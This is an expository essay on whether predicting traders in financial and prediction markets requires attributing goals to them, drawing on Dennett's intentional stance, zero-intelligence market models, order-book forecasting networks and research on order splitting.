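# Does predicting other traders require treating them as agents with goals?

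## What are the two ways of predicting a trader?

Prices in a financial market depend on what people are buying and selling, so traders try to forecast one another. One way is to look at what other traders have done before and extend the pattern. Another is to ask what they want and believe, and work out what someone with those aims and beliefs would do next. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the second method adds and whether a good forecaster can do without it.

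### A small market

The simplest example is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to whether a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new bridge opens to traffic by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.50, people commonly read the price as a 50% chance that the bridge opens on time. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, read the price of a 30-cent election contract the same way. They also note that the big platforms, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, now run on order books.

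An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader willing to pay up to $0.49 each for 100 contracts can leave a limit order in the book, where it stays until someone trades against it or she cancels it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once against the best offer on the other side. If the highest offer to buy is $0.49 and the lowest offer to sell is $0.51, the spread is the $0.02 gap between them, and the midpoint, $0.50, is roughly what people mean by "the price". Order flow is the sequence of buy and sell orders that reaches the market.

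Many of the standing offers come from market makers, who quote a buying price and a selling price at the same time. If one person sells a market maker 100 contracts at $0.49 and another buys 100 at $0.51, the market maker keeps $2. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) separates this income from the gain or loss on the contracts the market maker holds between trades, and considers the holdings harder to manage.

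They are harder because some traders know more than the market maker. Suppose the buyer at $0.51 is an engineer who knows that the bridge has just passed its last inspection. When the news comes out, the price rises to $0.70. The market maker has sold for $51 what is now worth $70, and the $19 loss cancels the income from more than nine of those $2 round trips.

The engineer is an informed trader because she knows something about the contract's value that the price does not yet reflect. Somebody who sells because the rent is due is a noise trader, whose orders carry no information about the bridge. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) presents a well-known model with a single insider, noise traders who trade at random, and competing market makers. The insider hides her orders among the random ones, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026)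 puts it, and the market makers set prices from the total.

### Two reasons to forecast the others

Other people's orders may reveal what they know. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) explains that in the standard models, a large purchase moves the price because other traders cannot rule out that the buyer knows something. Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price.

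How far a market maker should revise an estimate after an order depends on how likely the trader is to be informed. Suppose a market maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the bridge will open on time. One order in ten comes from somebody who knows whether it will, and everyone else buys or sells on a coin toss. If the bridge will open on time, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it won't, the probability is 0.45. By Bayes' rule, a purchase should move the market maker's estimate from 50% to 55%. If only one order in a hundred came from somebody who knew, the same purchase would justify a move to 50.5%.

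Few traders on real prediction markets seem to be informed. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports an analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who credited about 3% of the accounts with bringing most new information into prices. They also identified 1,950 accounts as candidates for trading on non-public information. The 3% can't be used directly in the calculation above because it is a share of accounts, and an informed account may trade far more than an ordinary one.

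The other reason is resale. Suppose a trader thinks the bridge contract is worth $0.60. It costs $0.50 today, but she expects it to trade at $0.40 tomorrow because a newspaper is about to print a gloomy story that she knows is wrong but thinks other people will believe. If she buys 100 contracts today, she expects to make $10 by holding them to 30 June, but to lose $10 if she has to sell tomorrow. If she waits and buys them tomorrow, she expects to make $20 by holding them to 30 June. She might even sell today and plan to buy back at $0.40, so it would be a mistake to take her sale as a sign that she doubted the bridge.

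These numbers are one-fiftieth of the ones the British economist John Maynard Keynes used in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment worth 30 if the market is going to value it at 20 in three months. Keynes called forecasting an asset's yield over its whole life "enterprise" and forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation". He likened speculation to a newspaper contest where entrants try to pick the faces other entrants will pick. He was writing about shares, which have no set date for paying out their true value. The bridge contract has one, so an owner who can afford to leave her money tied up until the end of June can ignore tomorrow's $0.40.

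A trader can also pay more than she thinks an asset is worth to keep, because she expects to resell it. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) describes a stock that pays a dividend of either one or nothing each period, and two groups of investors who disagree about the odds. After a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks the stock is worth 1.33 to keep and group 2 thinks it is worth 1.45. After a dividend, group 2 thinks it is worth 1.91. A member of group 1 can therefore buy after a period without a dividend, wait for a dividend, collect it, and sell to group 2 at 1.91. She puts the chance of a dividend next period at one half, and with the discounting in the example, the plan is worth 1.75 to her. So she will pay up to 1.75 for a stock that neither group then thinks is worth more than 1.45 to keep.

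Her profit depends on how group 2 will react to a dividend, whether or not the reaction is sensible. Harrison and Kreps assume that every investor foresees the price in every future contingency, an assumption they call heroic. Real traders need some way to predict those prices.

### The buyer who comes every morning

Suppose one trader has bought 100 bridge contracts every morning for ten days, at prices close to $0.50. What will she do tomorrow?

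Pattern extrapolation means forecasting her behaviour from regularities in past behaviour, without reference to what she wants or believes. The simplest version is to expect another 100. Laplace's rule of succession gives this a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. A better version would also use weekdays, recent prices and the records of thousands of other accounts, but it would still be pattern extrapolation as long as aims and beliefs played no part in the calculation.

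Goal attribution means assigning her goals and beliefs and working out what would serve those goals. This is difficult because several different goals fit the same ten purchases. She may want exactly 1,000 contracts and have split the order to avoid pushing the price up. She may think the contract is worth $0.60 and want to profit from it. Or she may run a ferry that will lose its passengers when the bridge opens, and be buying the contracts gradually as insurance.

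| Basis of the forecast | Tomorrow, if the price is $0.50 | Tomorrow, if the price is $0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten mornings of purchases, nothing else | Buys 100 | Buys 100, though she has never faced such a price |
| She wants 1,000 contracts in total | Buys none | Buys none |
| She thinks the contract is worth $0.60 | Buys 100 | Buys none, and may sell |
| She is insuring a ferry business bit by bit | Buys 100 | Probably buys 100 |

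A forecaster who picks the wrong goal can do worse than one who picks none. If the trader is insuring the ferry, predicting 100 for tomorrow will be more accurate than concluding that she finished at 1,000. But a forecaster can use goals to predict what she would do at $0.65, a price for which her own record has no examples. An extrapolator could fill that gap from other accounts if enough of them had faced a similar jump. Pattern extrapolation can also include noticing that people who buy in equal lots often stop at round totals.

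### Dennett's three stances

The best-known account of goal attribution comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its moves, and described three "stances" the player could take.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, she ignores the physics and assumes the machine will do what it was designed to do, just as anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it, as long as the clock isn't broken. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, and works out the best move for a player who wants to win.

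Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the procedure in steps, which apply easily enough to the morning buyer. The forecaster first decides to treat her as rational, then works out what she ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to assume she knows the truths that bear on her interests and that her experience has exposed her to. She trades this contract daily, so she presumably knows its price and has read the builder's latest announcement, but the forecaster has no reason to assume she knows tomorrow's inspection result. The forecaster next works out what she ought to want, starting with what nearly everybody wants, such as not losing money. Finally, the forecaster works out which action would serve those desires given those beliefs, and predicts that she will take it. The forecaster starts by assuming she is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as she does foolish things.

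Predicting the morning buyer this way doesn't require that the buyer really have goals, only that it act as if it did. It could be a person, a committee or forty lines of code. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a forecaster may call what she ascribes to a chess computer "beliefs" or "information", and the prediction comes out the same. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, but a trader doesn't need to settle that question to make a forecast.

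The predictor has to ask whether treating a trader as if she had goals improves the prediction. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. This belief and desire add nothing to the prediction, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose them to fit. "She wants to buy 100 contracts every morning" also adds nothing, because it only restates the trader's record. But "She thinks the contract is worth $0.60" implies that she will stop buying somewhere above $0.60, which nobody has yet seen her do.

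Dennett wrote that the stance notoriously fails to predict stock traders' exact purchases and sales, but that it can support great confidence in a looser forecast, such as that a particular trader will not buy utility shares today. In the bridge example, the trader's belief that the contract is worth $0.60 likewise rules out a purchase at $0.65, but it does not explain why she buys 100 rather than 120, or why she buys in the morning. Those details come from the record. In practice, a forecaster would probably use both the stance and the record.

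Pattern extrapolation doesn't exactly match any of Dennett's three stances. The closest match is his remark about people too erratic for the intentional stance. He thought that, with enough evidence of how such a person responds to things, one could fall back on a kind of design stance. The match is loose because the design stance proper relies on knowing what the parts of a system are for, and a list of past orders doesn't include that information.

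### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Does predicting other traders require treating them as agents?" can mean at least four things.

The question can mean whether attributing goals to traders improves forecasts of what they do. One can test this by giving two forecasters the same records, letting only one of them reason about the traders' goals, and comparing their errors.

The question can mean whether accurate forecasts require attributing goals to traders. Showing that attributing goals improves forecasts does not settle this, because reasoning about the ferry business might help a forecaster who has ten mornings of data and add nothing for one who has ten million. Dennett himself allowed that Martians with a complete physics could forecast Wall Street without attributing any beliefs.

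The question can be about whether a good extrapolator ends up representing goals without anyone telling it to. A program that has learned only from order records and forecasts the morning buyer very well might contain a number that tracks how many contracts she still wants. Somebody would have to look inside the program to find out, because one with no such number might make identical forecasts and so have the same error rate. As the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* brings out, Dennett drew a related distinction about the people being predicted. He separated the claim that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in their behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern exists in their brains.

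The question can also mean whether predicting a trader makes the predictor an agent. Here, a goal-directed agent is a system whose actions change with circumstances in ways that would keep serving some goal. A program that prints "she will stop buying at $0.60" has modelled somebody's goal, but may have none of its own. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reads Dennett as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well a given observer can predict the system by treating it as one. On that reading, the program's skill at predicting other people doesn't settle the relevant question, which is whether attributing goals to the program helps anyone predict what it will do.

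### One trader and the whole market

The answers to all four questions also depend on whether the forecaster is predicting one trader or the price that many traders produce together. Either can be easy to predict while the other is hard.

If 1,000 traders each buy or sell one contract on the toss of a coin, nobody can predict any one of them better than half the time. But their choices mostly cancel out. Purchases minus sales has a standard deviation of √1,000, about 32, so the imbalance will usually be a few per cent of all orders. When everybody responds to the same gloomy newspaper story, the choices stop cancelling out and the imbalance can suddenly grow.

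Some market-wide regularities depend very little on what traders think. Aldridge recounts a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder of "zero-intelligence" traders, simulated traders who bid at random. They achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as human traders did, but only when a rule forbade loss-making trades. The study is about who ends up trading with whom, not about forecasting tomorrow's price, but it gives a reason not to infer from an orderly market that its traders are clever.

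In the opposite case, a forecaster might know the morning buyer's plans exactly and still have no idea where the price will go, because the price also depends on everyone else.

Both reasons for forecasting other traders mostly require predicting their combined behavior. The market maker in Kyle's model learns from total order flow and doesn't need to identify the insider's orders. A trader who plans to resell tomorrow needs to predict tomorrow's price, regardless of who sets it. Individuals matter more when the market is small, and Lejmi describes Polymarket's order books as relatively thin. If only 200 bridge contracts change hands on a typical day, the morning buyer accounts for half of the purchases, and whether she stops at 1,000 matters to everyone who holds a contract.

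## How much of a market can be forecast without attributing goals to anyone?

Both reasons for forecasting other traders mostly concern their combined behaviour, so one way to find out how much goals matter is to model a market whose traders have none and see which features of real markets it still reproduces.

### Traders who bid at random

Many people blamed automated trading programs for the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon. His students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then asked him to enter one of his own. The program he wrote with Dan Gode had a single line of strategy. A seller picked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer picked a random price between zero and what the good was worth to it. When twelve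 copies traded with one another, Sunder reports, prices came close to the $82–86 that economic theory predicted from those costs and values.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, measured the allocative efficiency of such programs, which is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain they could have made. Suppose two buyers value a contract at $0.70 and $0.40, and two sellers will accept anything above $0.30 and $0.60. The total gain is largest, at $0.40, when the $0.70 buyer trades with the $0.30 seller and the other two don't trade. If the $0.70 buyer trades with the $0.60 seller instead, and the $0.40 buyer with the $0.30 seller, everybody makes a profit but the total gain is only $0.20, so efficiency is 50%.

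According to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), human traders and random programs that could not make a loss both came close to 99% efficiency in the experiments, while random programs that could make a loss reached about 90%. Sunder and Gode assumed a bug was responsible and spent months looking for it, then turned to a simple mathematical model with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade and any number of others who ought not to. Even in this model, expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

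The random programs predict prices much less well. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) simulated 150 trading periods with these programs and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for prices within a period, compared with 1.70 for human traders. The programs' prices kept swinging, and the swings started afresh each period. Gjerstad and Shachat also tested programs that use recent bids and offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. These programs had a median of 1.74. So, unlike the random model, a model in which traders seek profit and learn in a simple way reproduces the steadiness of human prices.

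Gjerstad and Shachat also reject Gode and Sunder's claim that the no-loss rule is part of the market. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what that is. On this view the rule describes a trader who turns down bad deals, which is a modest form of rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise concludes that the random traders are more rational than people had thought, since they improve their position even though they don't maximise anything. Sunder holds that a condition this weak hardly differs from the limits that markets impose on everyone.

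Whichever label is right, the simulation includes every trader's costs and values, and nobody could have forecast $82–86 without them. These are facts about what the traders want, so Gode and Sunder left their traders a crude kind of desire even though they removed strategy, memory and learning.

### Deriving the spread from random orders

*The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2003) removes the costs and values as well. In its model, impatient traders send market orders at random times, averaging μ shares per unit of time. Patient traders place limit orders at random prices, at a rate of λ shares per unit of price per unit of time. Limit orders to buy can be placed at any price below the lowest offer to sell, and limit orders to sell at any price above the highest offer to buy. Traders cancel waiting orders at random, at a rate δ. Every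 order is for σ shares, and buying and selling are equally common.

Each new order can change the best prices, which changes where later orders can land. Suppose the best offers are $0.48 and $0.52, and a random limit order to buy arrives at $0.50. New limit orders to sell must now be above $0.50, whereas a moment ago they could have landed at $0.49. This feedback makes the model hard to solve exactly, but Farmer and colleagues give an approximation for the average spread:

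spread = (μ/λ) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4)), where ε = σδ/μ

The ratio μ/λ is the width of the price range in which limit orders arrive as fast as market orders use them up. If market orders are frequent and limit orders sparse, both the range and the spread are wide. The quantity ε compares how many shares leave the book through cancellation with how many leave through market orders, and the spread widens as cancellation increases.

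The model also implies a rate at which prices wander. If the price makes a random walk, the variance of its change over a time t is D × t, where D is the price diffusion rate. Farmer and colleagues found from simulations that

D = k μ^(5/2) δ^(1/2) σ^(−1/2) λ^(−2)

where k is a constant. Doubling the density of limit orders therefore halves the spread and cuts D to a quarter, which halves the typical size of a price change. Doubling the rate of market orders multiplies D by about 5.7.

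They tested both formulas on eleven London Stock Exchange stocks from August 1998 to April 2000, which covered 434 trading days and roughly six million orders and cancellations. For each stock, they measured the average order rates, put them into the formulas, and compared the results with the average spread and diffusion rate over the same period. The spread formula explained 96% of the variance between stocks, and the diffusion formula explained 76%. If the predictions were perfect, the slope of actual against predicted values (both in logarithms) would be 1. It was 0.99 for the spread and 1.33 (with a margin of error of 0.25) for diffusion.

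These figures are remarkable for a model whose traders have no goals, but they rest on only eleven data points, one per stock. Real limit orders cluster near the best prices, while the model spreads them evenly, so Farmer and colleagues had to make one choice, the price window within which to count orders. They describe this choice as more or less arbitrary. In the model's favour, they derived the formulas before they looked at the data.

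However, the formulas don't forecast in the everyday sense. Farmer and colleagues compare them to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas to anyone who already knows its volume and temperature. To calculate tomorrow's spread in the bridge contract, a trader would need tomorrow's order rates. Farmer and colleagues call explaining those rates the harder problem and leave it for later. The model also doesn't determine whether the contract should trade at $0.50 or $0.70, and they think explaining the level of prices requires intelligent traders.

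### Random traders with beliefs

In a prediction market, most people care about the level of the price. In *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, Othman (2008) gave each random trader a belief b about the probability of an event. A coin toss decides whether the trader bids a random price between zero and b or offers to sell at a random price between b and $1. The trader has no memory and ignores the current price. Othman drew the beliefs from distributions whose average was the true probability and calculated the average price of a trade.

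| True probability | Price if beliefs are close together | Price if beliefs are moderately spread | Price if beliefs are widely spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $0.781 | $0.766 | $0.742 |
| 20% | $0.219 | $0.234 | $0.258 |

Likely events are priced too low and unlikely ones too high, a pattern economists call the longshot bias. This is probably because a trader who believes an event has a 20% chance can ask for anything from $0.20 to $1 but can bid only between zero and $0.20, which leaves more room for error above the true value than below it. Othman compared his prices with a study by Wolfers and Zitzewitz of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic prediction market, and found that the version with widely spread beliefs closely matched the prices people had produced.

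This shows that a longshot bias can appear without any trader reasoning about the others. The people in Iowa may still have been reasoning, since the economist Charles Manski had already derived the same bias from traders who maximise their expected profit. Because either kind of trader can produce the bias, a forecaster can't infer from it which kind she is facing.

Othman went further and argued against the view that a few well-informed traders keep prediction markets accurate. His model is poor evidence against that view because he set the average belief equal to the true probability, so the model assumes the accuracy that the view is meant to explain. Gómez-Cram and colleagues also found a small minority of well-informed accounts on Polymarket, which is evidence for the view Othman rejected.

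### Forecasting the next price move

Unlike these random models, the neural network in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (Sirignano and Cont, 2018) forecasts the next event from the record of past orders. Sirignano and Cont trained the network, which has a memory for past inputs, to forecast whether the next change in the midpoint would be up or down for about 1,000 NASDAQ stocks. They gave it the state of the order book and its history, but nothing about what any trader wanted.

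A coin toss gets half of these forecasts right. Sirignano and Cont also compared their networks with a more demanding baseline, a linear model, which adds up the same kinds of inputs with fixed weights. For most stocks, a network trained on a single stock's data beat the linear model for that stock by 5 to 10 percentage points. A single "universal" network trained on data from hundreds of stocks beat the linear models by around 10 points. Sirignano and Cont regard a gain of one point as significant in a market with millions of price changes.

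The universal network also worked on stocks that were not in its training data. Sirignano and Cont trained one version on 464 stocks and tested it on another 25. It was more accurate than the networks built specifically for those stocks in all 25 cases, by an average of 1.45 points, and only 0.15 points less accurate than a network trained on all 489. Its accuracy also held up in early 2017, more than a year and a half after the training data ended. At this time scale, the habits of the people who buy a particular company's shares seem to matter less for forecasting its price than whatever all stocks have in common.

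A forecaster can predict some price movements by counting the contracts on each side of the market. Suppose traders are offering to buy 2,000 bridge contracts at $0.49 and to sell only 50 at $0.51. If purchases and sales arrive at random, the 50 will usually run out first, and the midpoint between the two prices will rise. Mathematical models of random order flow had predicted a relation of this kind, and Sirignano and Cont found it in their network's forecasts across many stocks and periods.

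But the network used more than the current queue. It predicted better with a history of 5,000 price changes, about two hours of trading, than with a history of 100, so some predictive pattern in order flow lasts much longer than the queue at the best price.

The forecasts reach only to the next change in the midpoint, which came every 1.7 seconds on average, and the profit from a correct forecast may not cover the spread. If both best prices in the bridge market rise by a cent, a trader who foresaw it and bought at $0.51 can sell at only $0.50. Sirignano and Cont also did not compare their forecasts with any based on reasoning about why people trade, so their results show how well extrapolation does but not how much attributing goals would add.

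### Models that generate whole orders

Newer systems try to predict the next message to reach the exchange, which may be a new order, a cancellation or a trade. *LOBERT* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that learns from past messages which ones tend to follow. Its developers then adapt it to narrower tasks such as forecasting the midpoint. Prices and times are hard for a transformer to handle because it normally works with a fixed vocabulary. Some earlier systems dealt with this by splitting each message into dozens of pieces. LOBERT avoids that splitting, and *ByteGen* (2025) works on raw bytes instead of using such a vocabulary.

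In 2026 the methods became more varied. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) and *FlowLOB* (2026) use techniques familiar from image generators to turn random noise into a plausible result in steps. *Event History Over Scale* (2026) instead uses small transformers that produce forecasts quickly.

A program can generate realistic order flow without forecasting accurately. It could produce ten thousand orders for the bridge contract with the right mixture of sizes, prices and delays, and still do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether the next real order will be a purchase. Realism therefore can't replace a score like Sirignano and Cont's, which measures correct forecasts against a stated baseline.

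### Why purchases follow purchases

A flaw in the random model of Farmer and colleagues helps to explain why a long history is useful. The model's prices reverse direction too often, so a trader could profit by betting on reversals, which real markets don't allow. Farmer and colleagues reasoned that real orders must offset these extra reversals by coming in runs, with purchases tending to follow purchases.

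They do come in runs. Write +1 for a market order to buy and −1 for a market order to sell, and let C(τ) be the average product of the signs of two orders that are τ orders apart. If traders tossed coins, C(τ) would be zero. In real markets it is positive and falls very slowly, roughly as

C(τ) = c₀ τ^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1

The leading explanation is that large investors split their orders. Somebody who wants 100,000 shares would drive up the price if she bought them all at once, so she buys them in small pieces, and every piece is a purchase. Researchers call the whole intended purchase a metaorder. Lillo, Mike and Farmer (2005), in *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand*, turned this into a model with one central assumption, that the probability of a metaorder with L pieces falls as L^(−α−1), for some α above 1. Very long metaorders are then rare, but not nearly as rare as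 under a bell curve. The model's prediction is

γ = α − 1

The reasoning is mostly a matter of counting. Pick one market order at random. Long metaorders contain more orders, so the chance of having picked from one of length L is proportional to L × L^(−α−1), which is L^(−α). Adding up over all lengths, the chance that the metaorder still has at least t pieces to come is about t^(−(α−1))/α. Now suppose N traders are splitting orders and are equally active. An order that arrives τ orders later has a 1/N chance of coming from the same trader, who will have sent about τ/N orders in between. Orders from different metaorders agree no more often than chance, so only this case contributes, and

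C(τ) = (1/N) × (τ/N)^(−(α−1))/α

which falls as τ to the power −(α−1). A smaller α means more very long metaorders and a slower decline.

For Toyota shares in 2020, α was about 1.62. If ten equally active traders were splitting their orders and nobody else was trading, two orders placed ten orders apart would have a correlation of about 0.06, so they would have the same direction 53% of the time. For orders a thousand apart, the figure would be 50.2%. Any single past order is therefore weak evidence about a later one, but a forecaster can combine evidence from thousands of them.

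### The test in Tokyo

Lillo, Mike and Farmer could not test the model properly because they had no data linking orders to traders. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, obtained such data from the company that runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The data covered every stock from 2012 to 2020 and identified the trading account behind each order.

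Sato and Kanazawa first tested whether each trader's sequence of purchases and sales could have come from coin tosses, and classed the trader as a splitter if the test rejected this at the 1% level. Typically about a quarter of traders were splitters, and they sent about 80% of the market orders. For each stock and year with more than half a million transactions, the researchers then measured α from the lengths of the splitters' runs and γ from the order flow of the whole market. The two exponents lay close to the line γ = α − 1.

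Earlier work by Tóth and colleagues counts against the alternative explanation that the persistence came from traders copying one another. According to Sato and Kanazawa's companion paper, *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts* (2023), Tóth and colleagues split the correlation between orders into a same-trader part and a different-trader part. For orders far apart, the same-trader part was much larger.

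The test has some weak points. One account can belong to a broker who trades for several clients, so Sato and Kanazawa may have merged several people's plans into one. They also corrected a bias in their estimates of γ with a method based on the model they were testing, which makes the agreement a little less independent than it looks. The model's formula for calculating the number of splitters from c₀ gave estimates that were consistently too low, which they attribute to the unrealistic assumption that all splitters are equally active.

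If the model is right, the pattern in the order flow exists because people have intentions that they are hiding. Yet a forecaster can use the pattern without knowing this. She can measure c₀ and γ from public records and extrapolate. Her forecasts would be just as good if the orders came from machines that got stuck on "buy" or "sell" for random lengths of time. (Whether a network that has learned the pattern contains something that stands for the unfinished purchase is a separate matter.)

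Sato and Kanazawa didn't observe anyone's intentions either. They counted an unbroken run of orders in one direction from one trader as a metaorder, and started a new one after a gap of more than a business day. A trader's ten unrelated decisions to buy would look the same in their data as one plan carried out in ten orders.

Thinking about intentions still helped the people who built the model. Lillo, Mike and Farmer asked why a person would keep buying, which led them to predict that the decay of C(τ) would match the lengths of individual traders' runs, eighteen years before anyone could check this properly. Someone who had only plotted C(τ) would have had no reason to expect the match. The relation also works in reverse, so a forecaster with only public data can estimate the amount of hidden demand from how slowly the persistence fades.

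### One trader's next order

So far, pattern extrapolation has successfully predicted only averages over many orders or what happens in the next few seconds. This helps a market maker, who can change quotes at any moment, much more than the trader who plans to resell her bridge contracts tomorrow. Sirignano and Cont's network doesn't forecast prices a day ahead, and the formulas of Farmer and colleagues don't predict price levels.

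Forecasting without attributing goals is also less useful for predicting what a particular person will do. Still, the run lengths from Tokyo do give a forecast for a single trader. If the power law for Toyota holds for runs as short as ten, a splitter who has bought ten times in a row will buy at least once more with probability (10/11)^1.62, or about 86%. After a hundred purchases in a row, the figure is over 98%. The probability rises with the length of the run because long runs mostly come from people with very large orders to fill.

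This advice is good on average, but it is wrong once in every run, at the end. If the morning buyer wants exactly 1,000 bridge contracts, she finishes after ten mornings, and a forecaster who relies on run lengths gives an 86% chance to a purchase on the eleventh that won't happen. A forecaster who knew her target would give it no chance. These errors largely cancel out in a market with thousands of splitters, because some finish as others begin, but in a market as small as the bridge market, a single one also causes a large error in the forecast of total demand.

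More data about her could help. *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market* (2025) describes a generative model that forecasts the next message from one chosen trader rather than from the whole market. It takes in recent messages and snapshots of the order book, and gives a probability for each possible next piece of a message. A model like this could learn a trader's usual order sizes, her timing and her reactions to a thin order book without any mention of her goals. It could even learn where she tends to stop, if her record included enough completed purchases under similar conditions.

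The morning buyer's record contains one purchase, which doesn't show whether she has finished buying. Most forecasters wouldn't have even that record. Sato and Kanazawa needed special data from the exchange's owner to follow individual accounts, and a forecaster with only anonymous order flow can't tell which ten orders were hers.

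## Is attributing goals ever strictly necessary, or only economical?

Extrapolation failed with the morning buyer because there was too little data. A forecaster with unlimited data and time might never need to think about the buyer's goals.

### Martians on Wall Street

Dennett discussed a forecaster of this kind, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can follow every particle on Wall Street. They predict days ahead the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

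Dennett granted that the Martians would get all this right, but held that they would still miss something objective. Suppose a Martian predicts the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations with which a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have moved his fingers differently or chosen other words, or somebody else could have placed the order, without changing what happened next in the market. Dennett thought that a Martian who doesn't see that all these movements amount to the same order has missed a real pattern.

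The trouble with this argument is that the Martian can miss the pattern and still predict every event in Dennett's story correctly. It can also predict hypothetical events. To work out what would have happened had the broker sent a letter, the Martian can rearrange the particles in its model and apply the laws of physics again. It can't cover every way of placing the order in one short statement, as a person can, but it can get each case right.

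Dennett also imagined a prediction contest in which a Martian and an Earthling listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the whole journey, including a near-collision five miles away. Dennett thought the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knew almost none of the facts in the Martian's calculation.

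*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* replies that a rolling rock would be just as puzzling. An Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing for the rock to catch on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate the rock's path bounce by bounce would find this miraculous too. The Earthling's advantage in both cases is that she can tell roughly where something will end up without knowing how it will get there, and she can do this even for a rock, which has no goals.

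So the Martians don't need to attribute goals to anyone on Wall Street in order to predict it. (Whether they could do without goals when thinking about themselves is a separate matter.)

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, describing a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture mostly alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, stating that rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

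By this definition, a trader's goals are a real pattern if mentioning them shortens the description of her orders. For example, "She wants 1,000 contracts, in lots of 100, for no more than $0.60 each" could replace a long log of orders if the list of exceptions is short.

Two forecasters can reasonably use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a lot of errors when he decides what odds to accept. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he allows for an error rate of only 5%. Brown's forecasts are more accurate, but each one takes longer, so Jones may get richer by making more bets.

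Attributing goals can save an enormous amount of effort. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could also build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer could then predict the computer's next move by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move in her head. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it is the only one a person could use.

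Attributing goals is quick, but it can miss differences in timing and errors. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program works the way Mary's mind does, while Sally's produces the same actions by a different process, so her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Anyone who attributes Mary's goals to both robots will predict the same actions from them. For a forecaster predicting the next 1.7 seconds of an order book, a delay can matter as much as the action.

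### A table with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against the theory that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation. He described a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations instead of thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side's replies make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start that way, picks one, and types the next sentence from it. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster," even though it could converse as well as a person.

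A similar table could forecast a trader. Each row would contain one possible history of the market and what the trader does next. Copying any finite record of trades into such a table would make the table match that record perfectly. A perfect match therefore can't prove that the forecaster thought about goals, which seems a sound argument that attributing goals is not strictly necessary.

But the table would be absurdly large. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences in English. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the table must store 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

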